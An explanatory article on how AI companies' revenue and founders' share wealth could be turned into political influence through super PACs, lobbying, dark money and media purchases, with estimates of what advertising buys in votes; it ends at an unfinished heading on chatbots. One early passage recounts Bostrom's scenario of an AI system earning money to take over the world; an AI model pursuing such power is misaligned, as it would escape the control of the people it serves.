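# Converting AI-derived wealth into political influence: campaign spending, lobbying and media ownership

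## What it means to turn AI money into political influence

Companies and people with a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can earn money very quickly, and some already spend part of it on election advertising, lobbyists and organisations that campaign for or against AI laws. AI-derived wealth is the revenue, profit and share value that companies, founders, investors and employees gain from AI. Political influence is the ability to change what officials do or who holds office. It ranges from getting a meeting to controlling a government. How fast the wealth can buy influence depends on how each kind of purchase works and how long its slowest step takes.

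Economists have long treated political influence as something a group can buy. Gary Becker argued in 1983, in a passage quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that a group expands its influence by spending time and money on campaign contributions, political advertising and other pressure. In his model pressure groups compete, so what one group gets for its money depends on what its opponents spend. *Law Proofing the Future* also cites the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that the costs of lobbying and campaigning rise faster than the size of the group seeking a favour. When that group is larger, fewer people remain to pay for the favour, so each of them loses more and fights harder against it. By that reasoning, a handful of AI companies should be able to spend little to win a favour that costs every citizen a little, but should have to spend far more if it costs a well-organised group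 a lot.

### Why people ask the question

The worry is more than a decade old. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists economic productivity among six abilities that could help an AI system take control of the world, because the system could use it to earn "money to spend on taking over the world". Bostrom had in mind an AI system acting for itself, whereas later writers worry more about the people who own one. In the same reading group, one participant imagined a trading system that gathered trillions of dollars, and another objected that the world would permanently close its stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant.

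Buying influence looks like an early route to power because an AI company would probably have money before it had factories or weapons. Customers pay for an AI service once it is useful, and investors pay earlier in the hope of future revenue. Physical capacity grows more slowly, even on bold assumptions. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output would double roughly once a year in a fully automated economy, compared with once every few decades now. A company that began with few factories would need several doublings, and so several years, before its industrial capacity alone could intimidate a government.

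Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) a concentration of wealth so great that "a small group of people effectively controls government policy with their influence". He argues that democracies work partly because the economy needs the population as a whole, and that citizens whose labour nobody needs lose a means of pressing their government. Amodei can imagine personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars. He fears that the problem has already begun, citing technology companies' reluctance to criticise the US government and the government's support for extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI. This evidence is as consistent with a government that frightens companies as with companies buying influence.

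Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes the case at greater length in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Hadshar sees three ways in which AI could concentrate power among very few people: deliberate seizures of power, a decline in most people's ability to understand events, and economic forces that make some actors rich enough to "influence or bypass" existing institutions. In the third, if AI outperforms people at most tasks, income moves from workers to the owners of AI systems. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour, and a similar share might one day pay for AI labour. The owners could then spend their money on running more copies of a system to do their work, without having to recruit or persuade anyone.

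Using AI wealth to influence an institution is different from using it to bypass one. A company that grew richer than the rest of the world combined, or that claimed the resources of outer space first, would bypass governments. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would stay in place but lose its financial reason to serve citizens, and lobbying and misinformation could distort elections further. On the ordinary buying of influence, the 80,000 Hours profile asserts that concentrated wealth makes it easier for the richest to gain political power, but it doesn't estimate how much that power would cost or when they would buy it.

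Hadshar calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and gives many reasons for doubt. To outgrow the world, an actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. AI revenue would at first fall far short of $50 trillion, because businesses take time to adopt new systems. AI may also never become that capable, or ordinary taxes and regulation may spread the gains. Voters, journalists and current office holders have strong reasons to resist a newcomer, if they can tell what is happening. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post announcing the profile, Hadshar calls it a "waymarker" with no consensus behind it. Hadshar also reports that some specialists worry mainly about deliberate seizures of power, while others worry more about economic forces.

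The sharpest challenge came from Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 and pointed out that even the richest people alive cannot simply decide major policies. Hadshar answered that elections could continue but stop mattering, with parties using biased AI systems to pick candidates who suit the technology companies, and voters choosing whoever offers the best state handouts. That scenario is set in a world where nobody has a job, so it leaves open what a large fortune can buy in the next few years, while people still work, pay taxes and vote on issues other than handouts.

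Hadshar's comparison with oil states is relevant to the same gap. Norway has stayed democratic with about 30% of its revenue from oil, while the Gulf states, at about 70%, and Equatorial Guinea, at about 90%, have little democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money came, or because oil's share of revenue stayed low. Only the first explanation would reassure established democracies, and these cases are too few to show which is right.

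A more modest fear, raised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, is that leading AI laboratories could pre-empt or constrain attempts to regulate them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists company influence among fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and expects companies to lobby against restraint as they lobby against regulation now. Barnett considers this influence reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. On that view, bought influence does the most harm when it delays a rule until after something irreversible has happened.

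### Four levels of influence

People arguing about money in politics often treat a small kind of influence as proof of a larger one. Each level of influence needs its own evidence, because a donor can get a meeting without getting a law passed, and a company can stop one bill without running the country.

| Level | What the buyer obtains | What would show that money caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a hearing | An official or senior aide listens | Donors get meetings that similar people who gave nothing do not |
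| Blocking or shaping one rule | A bill, regulation or contract comes out differently | The outcome moves with the spending while other pressures stay the same |
| Changing who holds office | A different candidate wins | Spending moves more votes than the margin of victory |
| Controlling a government | Officials follow the buyer on most important decisions, and opponents cannot easily remove them | The buyer keeps winning against strong opponents, on matters the public cares about |

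Money can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another in the same contest. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, according to Gautam Mukunda's Bloomberg column *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (ThePrint, 2026). Different companies and executives backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda calls the result a draw, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. If legislators vote differently out of that fear, the money has shaped a rule regardless of who won the seat, though Mukunda gives no example of a vote that changed.

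Mukunda's historical example, the British East India Company, reaches the top of the scale. Chartered in 1600, the company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and ruled much of India for about a century, controlling governments there with some 260,000 soldiers. Its position in London was weaker. In the 1770s almost one in four members of Parliament's lower house owned shares in the company or took money from it, but the allies it bought could not stop Britain from taking away its lands and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857. The company is also a poor guide to what a fortune can buy quickly, because it won Bengal's taxes 165 years after receiving its charter.

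### The steps of the conversion lag

The conversion lag is the time from earning money to a political change that the money caused. It has five steps:

1. Earn: a company takes in revenue, or investors raise the value of its shares.
2. Make spendable: the company sets cash aside, or its owners sell shares or borrow against them, because a fortune on paper cannot pay for an advertisement.
3. Deploy: someone sets up or chooses an organisation, hires staff and spends the money on advertising, lobbyists, donations or a newspaper.
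4. Change behaviour: a voter votes differently, or an official takes a meeting, drops a clause or switches sides.
5. Change policy: a law passes or fails, an agency issues a rule, or a new office holder starts to govern.

The steps can overlap. Investors may pay for expected AI revenue years before the company earns it, so a founder can spend on politics while the company still loses money. The lag also depends on how much influence a donor wants. A donor who wants only to be heard needs just the first four steps, and the fourth may take no longer than arranging a meeting.

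Anyone who wants a different legislature has to wait for an election. Voters choose the US House of Representatives every two years, so a donor with money ready the week after one election must wait almost two years for the next. More money can speed up some steps, such as hiring, but it can't bring the election forward. A credible threat to spend against a legislator can work sooner, because the legislator may change position months before the election to avoid the spending.

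### Channels and legal vehicles

Campaign advertising is meant to change whether or how people vote. Donors try to influence the behaviour of sitting legislators by giving them money or threatening to fund their opponents. Lobbyists meet officials and supply them with arguments, information and draft wording. Long-term donors build networks of think tanks, candidates and staff, and some form personal ties with leaders. Owners of newspapers, broadcasters and social media platforms can change what the public reads and hears.

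AI companies also have influence that they did not buy through these channels. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, which gives their advice weight even when they spend nothing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that if both sides in a political contest use the best persuasive systems, the companies that build and control those systems gain leverage over both. A study that attributes all of this influence to spending will overstate the effect of money.

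Political money in the United States takes a few legal forms. One is hard money, which is donated directly to a candidate or party. Federal law caps these donations, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the caps. For the election cycle that ended on 3 November 2026, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, and could give a national party committee $44,300 a year, according to Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The FEC's chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* lists a higher cap of $132,900 a year for special party accounts. The caps make hard money nearly useless for spending a fortune, because giving away $100 million in gifts of $7,000 would require more than 14,000 candidates.

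A super PAC, or independent expenditure-only political action committee, has no such cap. Since court rulings in 2010, individuals, companies and unions have been able to give it unlimited sums, as the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains. It may spend the money for or against candidates but may not give anything to them. Its spending must also be independent, which means the committee may not act in concert with a candidate, campaign or party, or at their request or suggestion, according to the FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*.

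A super PAC is quick to set up. A committee must register within 10 days of passing $1,000 in contributions or spending in a calendar year. Venable's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the requirements as a registration form, a tax identification number, a bank account and a treasurer, without whom the committee can't receive or spend money. The paperwork adds only days to the conversion lag. Finding good staff and buying advertising slots can take longer.

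Donors who want privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the US tax code. It can lobby without limit and do some election work without having to name its donors to the public, which is why people call its political spending dark money. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor and may leave the original giver unnamed. AI safety campaigners also use 501(c)(4)s. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, reports that one of these, Public First Action, does not disclose all its donors. Its only confirmed large funder is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections.

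Registered lobbying leaves a clearer record because federal law requires lobbyists to register and report their income or spending. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) puts federal lobbying spending by eight large technology companies at $71 million in 2025. *The Influence Machine* gives a figure of more than $100 million for technology companies with major AI operations, presumably because it counts more companies. Neither total isolates spending on AI issues, because these companies also lobby on tax, privacy and competition law.

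### Why money and success go together

Candidates with more money usually win, and bills with rich backers often pass, but neither fact shows that the money caused the result. Suppose donors gave $1 million to every candidate who was ten points ahead in the polls and nothing to anyone else. The funded candidates would win nearly every race even if the money changed no votes. Donors who want officeholders to be grateful to them have good reason to back likely winners, so some of the link between money and winning is reverse causation, in which the expected victory attracts the money.

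The error can also hide a real effect. Legislators at risk of losing their seats tend to raise and spend more than safe ones, so heavy spending can accompany defeat even when the money helped. Companies lobby hardest on bills that matter to them and are already moving, so lobbying looks powerful if the bill was going to pass anyway and useless if it was bound to fail. Donors also favour politicians who agree with them, so a vote that pleases a donor may be one the politician would have cast without the donation.

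A natural experiment gets around this by using an accident of law, geography or timing that changed the amount of money for reasons unrelated to the likely result. For example, two neighbouring counties in the same state may have similar voters but receive their television broadcasts from different cities, and campaigns may buy far more advertising in one city than in the other. If the counties voted alike before the advertising and differently after it, the advertising is a plausible cause. A randomised experiment goes further, because the researchers decide at random who gets a message or which legislative office hears that a visitor is a donor.

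Both methods measure the effect of actual spending in a particular place and year. Neither directly shows what ten times as much would do, which is the question AI fortunes raise. Comparing neighbouring counties also misses much of what happens when spending is large enough to make news, because opponents then raise their own money and voters in both counties hear who is paying.

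## How AI earnings become money that can be spent on politics

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects a recent period's sales over a full year. Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's was above $40 billion in mid-August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Anthropic reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier,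 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Neither company has yet collected a full year's revenue at those rates. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

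AI revenue belongs to the companies. Their founders, investors and employees mostly own shares, whose price depends on how much buyers expect the company to earn. Each group has to take different steps before it can pay for a political advertisement.

### What a company has left after paying for computing

An AI company's largest bill is for the computers that train and run its models. Anthropic had $4.58 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to prospectus figures in a table by SmartAsset, a personal-finance site. That is $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, before salaries.

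Anthropic's finances have since improved. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its operations generated cash for the first time, bringing in $3.9 billion more than they used. OpenAI is in a weaker position. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than its revenue, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

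Much of the future revenue is already committed. Anthropic has made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year on average, well above its annual revenue at October's pace. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while the commitments stay fixed. A fast-growing AI company therefore has much less money to spend freely than its revenue suggests. Its managers also have a reason to spend on computing rather than politics as long as they expect more computing to bring in more customers.

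In the meantime, investors' money can pay for politics. Anthropic held about $131.85 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September, before it listed its shares, and $1 billion would have been less than 1% of that. US company law generally lets managers and directors decide on political spending without a shareholder vote, so a company with cash can pay a lobbyist or a super PAC within weeks of deciding to. In 2026, while still reporting operating losses, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

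The money AI laboratories spend on computing becomes other companies' income. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, made a net profit of $65.3 billion in a single quarter. The AI company that could spend the most on politics out of profit is therefore a chipmaker rather than a laboratory.

### Founders: listings, lock-ups, taxes and loans

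Anthropic's seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the November 2026 offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $140 billion. The company does not plan to pay dividends, so the founders have to sell shares or borrow against them to raise large sums.

A stock listing creates a public market for a company's shares, but insiders usually sign lock-up agreements, which forbid them to sell for a set period so that a rush of selling does not push down the price. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's founders face a lock-up of up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, with some shares eligible for release after about 180 days. Trading began 16 days after the 2026 midterm elections, too late for the listing to fund any spending on them. The founders should be free to sell almost a year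 before the elections of November 2028.

Most founders who sell shares to pay for politics give up some control of their company, but Anthropic's founders would not. A company they own jointly has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), although a separate trust elects most of the board. Each founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares they owned at the listing to have a say in how that company votes.

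A Californian who sells shares that cost almost nothing pays up to 23.8% in federal tax on the gain and up to 13.3% in state tax, so selling $1 billion of shares can leave about $630 million to spend. A donor can avoid the tax on the gain by giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which then sells them. Borrowing against the shares also avoids the tax, because a loan is not income. But a bank will lend only part of the shares' value and may demand more collateral if the price falls, and lock-up agreements commonly forbid using the shares as collateral.

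Founders of companies that went public long ago can raise cash faster. The fortune of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud company Oracle, grew by roughly $90 billion in one day in September 2025, after Oracle reported a surge in cloud contracts with AI companies. Ellison has pledged hundreds of millions of Oracle shares as security for personal loans, according to the company's annual statements to shareholders. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang scheduled share sales in March 2025, began selling in June and had raised about $1 billion by the end of October. The wait from March to June was largely a legal requirement, because executives who schedule sales in advance must wait about three months before selling, to prevent them from trading on inside information.

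The Anthropic founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. US charities may not take part in election campaigns, so the founders' charitable gifts cannot pay for a super PAC's advertisements, though they can pay for policy research and limited lobbying.

### Investors and employees

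Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google owns about 14%, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Both have plenty of cash from other businesses and could raise their political spending without selling any Anthropic shares. A venture capital fund has to sell its shares or hand them to its backers, usually after a lock-up. Many of those backers are pension funds and universities that stay out of elections. Political donations are more likely to come from the fund's partners, who keep part of the profit.

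Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in shares, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees surely hold far more than recent ones. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Together with former staff and non-founder directors and officers, they could sell up to 315 million shares that day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, according to MarketWatch's calculations from the prospectus (*The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Across all holders, about 1.3 billion more shares become sellable in four steps between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027. Many employees must still wait until spring to sell or give away most of their shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*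 (Pollard, 2026).

Employees of a private company can sometimes sell their shares before it goes public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, but its staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. In 2026 the company offered to buy back another $7 billion from current and former staff, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI began preparing the buyback after a funding round in March, and the plan was reported by August. A private company decides when employees can sell and how much, so they can't time their sales to suit an election.

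Anthropic's donation programme gives staff a strong reason to choose charity over politics. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. A longer-serving employee can therefore turn a dollar of shares into four dollars for charity, whereas selling those shares to fund a super PAC would leave perhaps 63 cents after tax. About half the staff take part. Much of the donated money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no payout deadline.

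Shareholders and staff may also want opposite things from politics. Shareholders who bought for profit may want a company to fight costly rules, or to stay out of politics if a fight would anger customers and officials. Many Anthropic employees joined for its safety mission, and the company warned in its prospectus that some could leave if they felt it was not living up to those values. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI workers' political donations went against their leaders' politics and matched Anthropic's. The growth of one AI company can therefore pay for both sides of a contest, with managers spending the company's cash on one side and employees spending money from their shares on the other.

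### What 1% of revenue would pay for

One per cent of $100 billion in annualised revenue is $1 billion a year. The table compares that sum with the cost of several ways to gain political influence. The totals for federal elections and lobbying come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. The 2025–26 figure is a 2025 forecast by the advertising firm AdImpact, and the figures for AI lobbying and Barack Obama's campaign come from The Counterfactual, a newsletter on AI safety. There is no final total for the 2026 election because political committees don't file their year-end accounts until January 2027. The 2022 midterms cost about $9 billion.

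| Item | Cost | What $1 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| All spending on the 2024 federal elections | About $16 billion | One-sixteenth |
| Political advertising in 2025–26, all levels of government (forecast) | $10.8 billion | Less than a tenth |
| Federal lobbying by every industry, 2024 | $4.4 billion | Less than a quarter |
| Federal lobbying by the AI industry, 2025 | $105 million | More than nine years |
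| Obama's 2012 re-election campaign | $1.1 billion | About nine-tenths |
| *The Washington Post*, sold in 2013 | $250 million | Four times the price |
| Paramount, owner of the CBS television network, 2025 merger | About $8 billion | One-eighth |

At this level of spending, an AI company could outspend its whole industry's lobbyists and buy a national newspaper, but it could not, in a single year, match the spending on a national election or buy a television network. Personal fortunes could pay for more. If the Anthropic founders honor their pledge, they will be left with a fifth of their shares, which was worth about $28 billion at the offer price. After tax that might leave $18 billion, more than all sides spent on the 2024 federal elections. Nvidia makes enough profit in a week to match what all industries combined spend on federal lobbying in a year. No AI fortune comes close to the roughly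 $7 trillion the US government spends each year, so none could yet replace taxpayers as the government's main source of money.

A donor doesn't have to match a national total, because a few close races can decide which party controls Congress. Fortunes held in shares can shrink quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two sessions later, which cut the value of the founders' holdings by about $16 billion.

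### Too few organisations to use the money well

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expected many newly rich laboratory employees to struggle to find a good use for their money once it was in the bank. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of groups in Washington work on AI safety, and that most of them follow the same strategy. New donors could give large sums to those few groups and provoke a backlash, or they could hold off.

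In Leicht's view, a group can use money well only if it has a reputation and can get things done. That requires some years in Washington, senior staff whom officials already trust, and messages tested on voters. Donors can pay for all of this, but it takes time to build. Leicht warns that groups assembled hastily after the listings would be too brittle for a fight that voters are following closely. A small cluster of similar groups is also an easy target, because opponents can attack them all at once, perhaps with a fraction of their budget.

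Supporters of concentrating money in one coalition reply that a single well-funded group can find the most effective way to apply pressure and put all its resources into it. Leicht answers that extra money soon stops helping. Once a group has found a message that politicians will stand by, more spending mostly goes into expensive election fights, where even $19 million did not win the New York primary for the safety candidate. One lost race is weak evidence for a general rule. Leicht also admits to a bias, having liked a draft federal AI bill that the leading safety groups rejected, and so has a reason to want groups with other views.

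The Counterfactual is more hopeful about politics. It estimates that AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers, the people who choose which projects to fund, and concludes that research could not absorb billions of dollars. It argues that advertising, film-making and election campaigns could, because those industries already exist and have experience reaching a mass audience. This shows that donors could spend the money quickly, but Leicht doubts that they could spend it well. The newsletter's own example, a documentary about AI with an Oscar-winning director and strong reviews, supports some of that doubt because it took only $713,480 at the US box office.

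The shortage matters less to donors who back a party. Elon Musk, whose fortune comes mainly from the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). He could give so much so quickly because the candidates, consultants and super PACs were already in place. But a donor who wants a particular AI law may find no group or candidate that supports it. Leicht advises such donors to announce, before they can sell their shares, what they would fund, and urges established foundations to pay for new groups in the meantime.

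## How many votes campaign advertising buys

Super PACs spend most of their money on advertising and some of the rest on door-to-door canvassing. Ads and canvassers can persuade an opponent's supporter to switch sides, which narrows the gap between the candidates by two votes, or get a supporter who would have stayed at home to vote, which narrows it by one. Political scientists have measured both effects and found that switching is rare in the elections that decide control of Congress.

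### Why one more message rarely changes a vote

The most discouraging evidence for donors comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 existing studies, mostly randomised experiments, in which real campaigns contacted some voters and left similar voters alone. They added nine new studies, run with a national canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of about zero. Their best guess is that it persuades one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

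Kalla and Broockman think the party label is the main reason for this result. By October most voters have heard the arguments they care to remember, and they can infer from the label on the ballot which candidate probably agrees with them. Few people now hold views that draw them to both parties, so a new fact could sway few voters. Opposing advertisements do not explain the result, because the experiments chose voters at random and the other side could not have aimed its replies at the people who got the extra message.

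Advertisements shown long before an election do persuade people, but the effect fades. In 2006, eleven months before the election, a campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when its advertisements would start in each of 18 media markets, the areas that share local television stations. The advertisements raised the candidate's support by about 5 percentage points, but almost all of the gain disappeared within one to two weeks, according to *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018). A donor who spends heavily in the spring may therefore gain few votes in November. The fading also helps a donor who gets rich late in the campaign, because money that arrives in September can still buy advertisements in the final weeks, when they matter most, though at higher prices.

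One exception is a mail campaign that gained almost 4 points by first surveying voters to find the persuadable ones, then telling them about an opponent's unpopular position. But most voters do not answer such surveys, so the method reaches few people. In a briefing for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe a canvassing group that ran experiments early in 2016 to learn which kinds of voter responded. In one state, using the results to choose which doors to knock on gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than using polls and intuition. A rich donor can pay for such research, but it has to begin months before the election, and in some elections it finds no responsive group.

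Turnout is easier to change. Donald Green and Alan Gerber, who have reviewed turnout experiments for two decades, estimate that canvassers gain roughly one extra voter for every 15 people they talk to. A campaign can gain votes this way only from supporters who would otherwise stay at home and who will open the door, which limits the total.

### Television does better, especially in races few people follow

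The estimate of zero effect is less certain for television, because only two of the experiments near a general election tested it. Spenkuch and Toniatti studied television advertising with a natural experiment, comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a media-market border. In the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, a candidate's margin over the opponent grew by about half a percentage point when the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for that candidate than for the opponent.

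Half a point can decide a close state, but it is a small effect for dozens of advertisements per person. The persuasion rate (the share of people not already convinced who change their vote) was between 0.01% and 1.1%. Estimated persuasion rates for the arrival of a new television channel are many times higher.

John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw applied the border-county method to more than 4,500 contests between 2000 and 2018, from president to state treasurer. In a presidential race, a campaign that airs 1,000 more advertisements than its opponent gains about 0.2 points of the vote, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*. Each advertisement's effect was two to four times larger in races for governor, the Senate and the House, and 10 to 19 times larger in contests for offices such as state attorney general. Even so, Vavreck told The New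 Republic that the effects of advertising "are small and go away quickly."

The two teams disagree about how television advertising wins votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered voters on either side of a market border and concluded that much of the effect comes from changing which party's supporters turn out. Sides and colleagues found little sign of this. If advertisements for a Democratic Senate candidate brought more Democrats to the polls, Democrats in other races on the same ballot should also have gained votes, but they mostly did not. Their surveys showed instead that advertising changed people's opinions of candidates they barely knew. This better explains why advertising has larger effects in obscure races, since a voter who turns out for one contest usually votes in the others, and higher turnout would therefore affect them all.

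The quality of an advertisement also matters, and campaigns can spend money to improve it. Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 tests that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 survey respondents. Some advertisements were noticeably more persuasive than others, but the usual theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which, so campaigns had to test them to find out. Testing mostly helps the richer side, because a small campaign can't afford to show a better advertisement to many people.

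### Why primaries are cheaper

In a primary, every candidate belongs to the same party, so party labels don't help voters choose. Many voters know nothing about the candidates and may choose the one name they recognise. Turnout is also low. If 60,000 people vote in a House primary and the leader is 4 points ahead, 1,200 people switching from the leader to the runner-up would tie the race.

The experimental evidence for primaries is limited. Kalla and Broockman describe clear effects, but their pooled estimate of 4.5 points rests on seven results from five studies, and the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. The two most precise results were gains of 0.4 points for recorded phone calls and 1.4 points for mail. The case that primaries are cheap to influence depends more on low turnout and on the television findings for little-known candidates.

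Opponents can also use the low price, as rival AI billionaires did in New York's 12th district in 2026.

### What it would cost to flip a House seat

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House general election, and one candidate is on course to win by 52% to 48%, a gap of 12,000 votes. Each person who switches sides narrows the gap by two votes, so the trailing candidate needs about 6,000 voters to switch, or 2% of the total.

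If a donor mailed every voter once, about 375 would switch their vote at the best guess of one in 800, or about 1,700 at the optimistic estimate of one in 175. To reach 6,000 switches, further mailings would have to work as well as the first, and there is no evidence from the experiments that they would.

One way to price television advertising is to use the presidential estimate. Closing a 4-point gap would take eight times the half-point effect, so each adult in the district would have to see about 176 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other. With 600,000 adults, that is about 106 million viewings, which would cost about $3.2 million at $30 per thousand.

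The alternative is to count broadcasts. If a House advertisement is two to four times as effective as a presidential one, a lead of 1,000 broadcasts adds 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, and gaining 2 points requires a lead of 2,500 to 5,000. Campaigns and outside groups paid an average of about $650 per broadcast in 2015–16. Stations must offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election, but they can charge super PACs more. Broadcasts also cost far more in big-city markets than in rural ones, so $2,000 per broadcast is a reasonable high estimate.

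| Method | What the donor buys | Cost | Cost per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail to every voter, at $1 each | 375 to 1,700 switches, too few to win | $300,000 | $175 to $800 |
| Television, priced by viewings | 6,000 switches | $3.2 million | About $530 |
| Television, at $650 a broadcast | 6,000 switches | $1.6 million to $3.3 million | $270 to $540 |
| Television, at $2,000 a broadcast | 6,000 switches | $5 million to $10 million | $830 to $1,700 |

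The television rows hold only if the hundredth advertisement works as well as the first. Spenkuch and Toniatti find tentative signs of constant returns, but only within the range that campaigns have tried, and a lead of 176 advertisements per person is eight times the typical difference between candidates in their data. The rows also hold only if the opponent does not respond. The effect depends on the lead in advertisements rather than the total number, so the donor gains no votes if the other side matches every broadcast.

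If 40 House seats are competitive, doing this in all of them would cost between about $65 million and $400 million. One per cent of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 would pay for that at least twice. House races already attract spending on this scale, with each party's main House super PAC spending more than $200 million in 2024.

Persuadable voters would run out sooner. In the example, 156,000 people plan to vote for the leading candidate. At Spenkuch and Toniatti's highest estimated persuasion rate, 1.1%, advertising would win over about 1,700 of them, the same number as the optimistic estimate for mail. That would overturn a lead of about 1 point, but not a 4-point lead. Donors could spend far more, but they would be paying to repeat messages to people who have already decided.

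Small effects can still decide which party controls a closely divided House. In 2024 Republicans won their majority by about 7,300 votes across the three closest districts they carried. Democrats would have won control if fewer than 4,000 people in those districts had switched sides, which would have cost perhaps $7 million even at the highest price in the table. Nobody knew beforehand which three districts would matter, so a donor would have had to spend in dozens, which someone with an AI fortune could afford. That spending would improve one party's chance of winning control, but control doesn't guarantee a majority for a particular AI law.

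Votes look much cheaper in France. Yasmine Bekkouche, Julia Cagé and Edgard Dewitte studied French and British parliamentary elections between 1993 and 2017. To isolate the effect of spending, they used changes in French funding rules that hurt some candidates more than others, depending on how they had been funded. Spending raised vote shares in both countries, though by much less for extreme parties than for mainstream ones. In an earlier version of their work, they estimated that a vote cost about €6 in French parliamentary elections and €32 in municipal ones. French candidates face tight spending limits and can't buy television advertisements, so they spend little, and an extra leaflet may reach someone who has heard almost nothing from them. The low price probably depends on the limits and is unlikely to last if much more money enters campaigns.

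### How AI chatbots change the price

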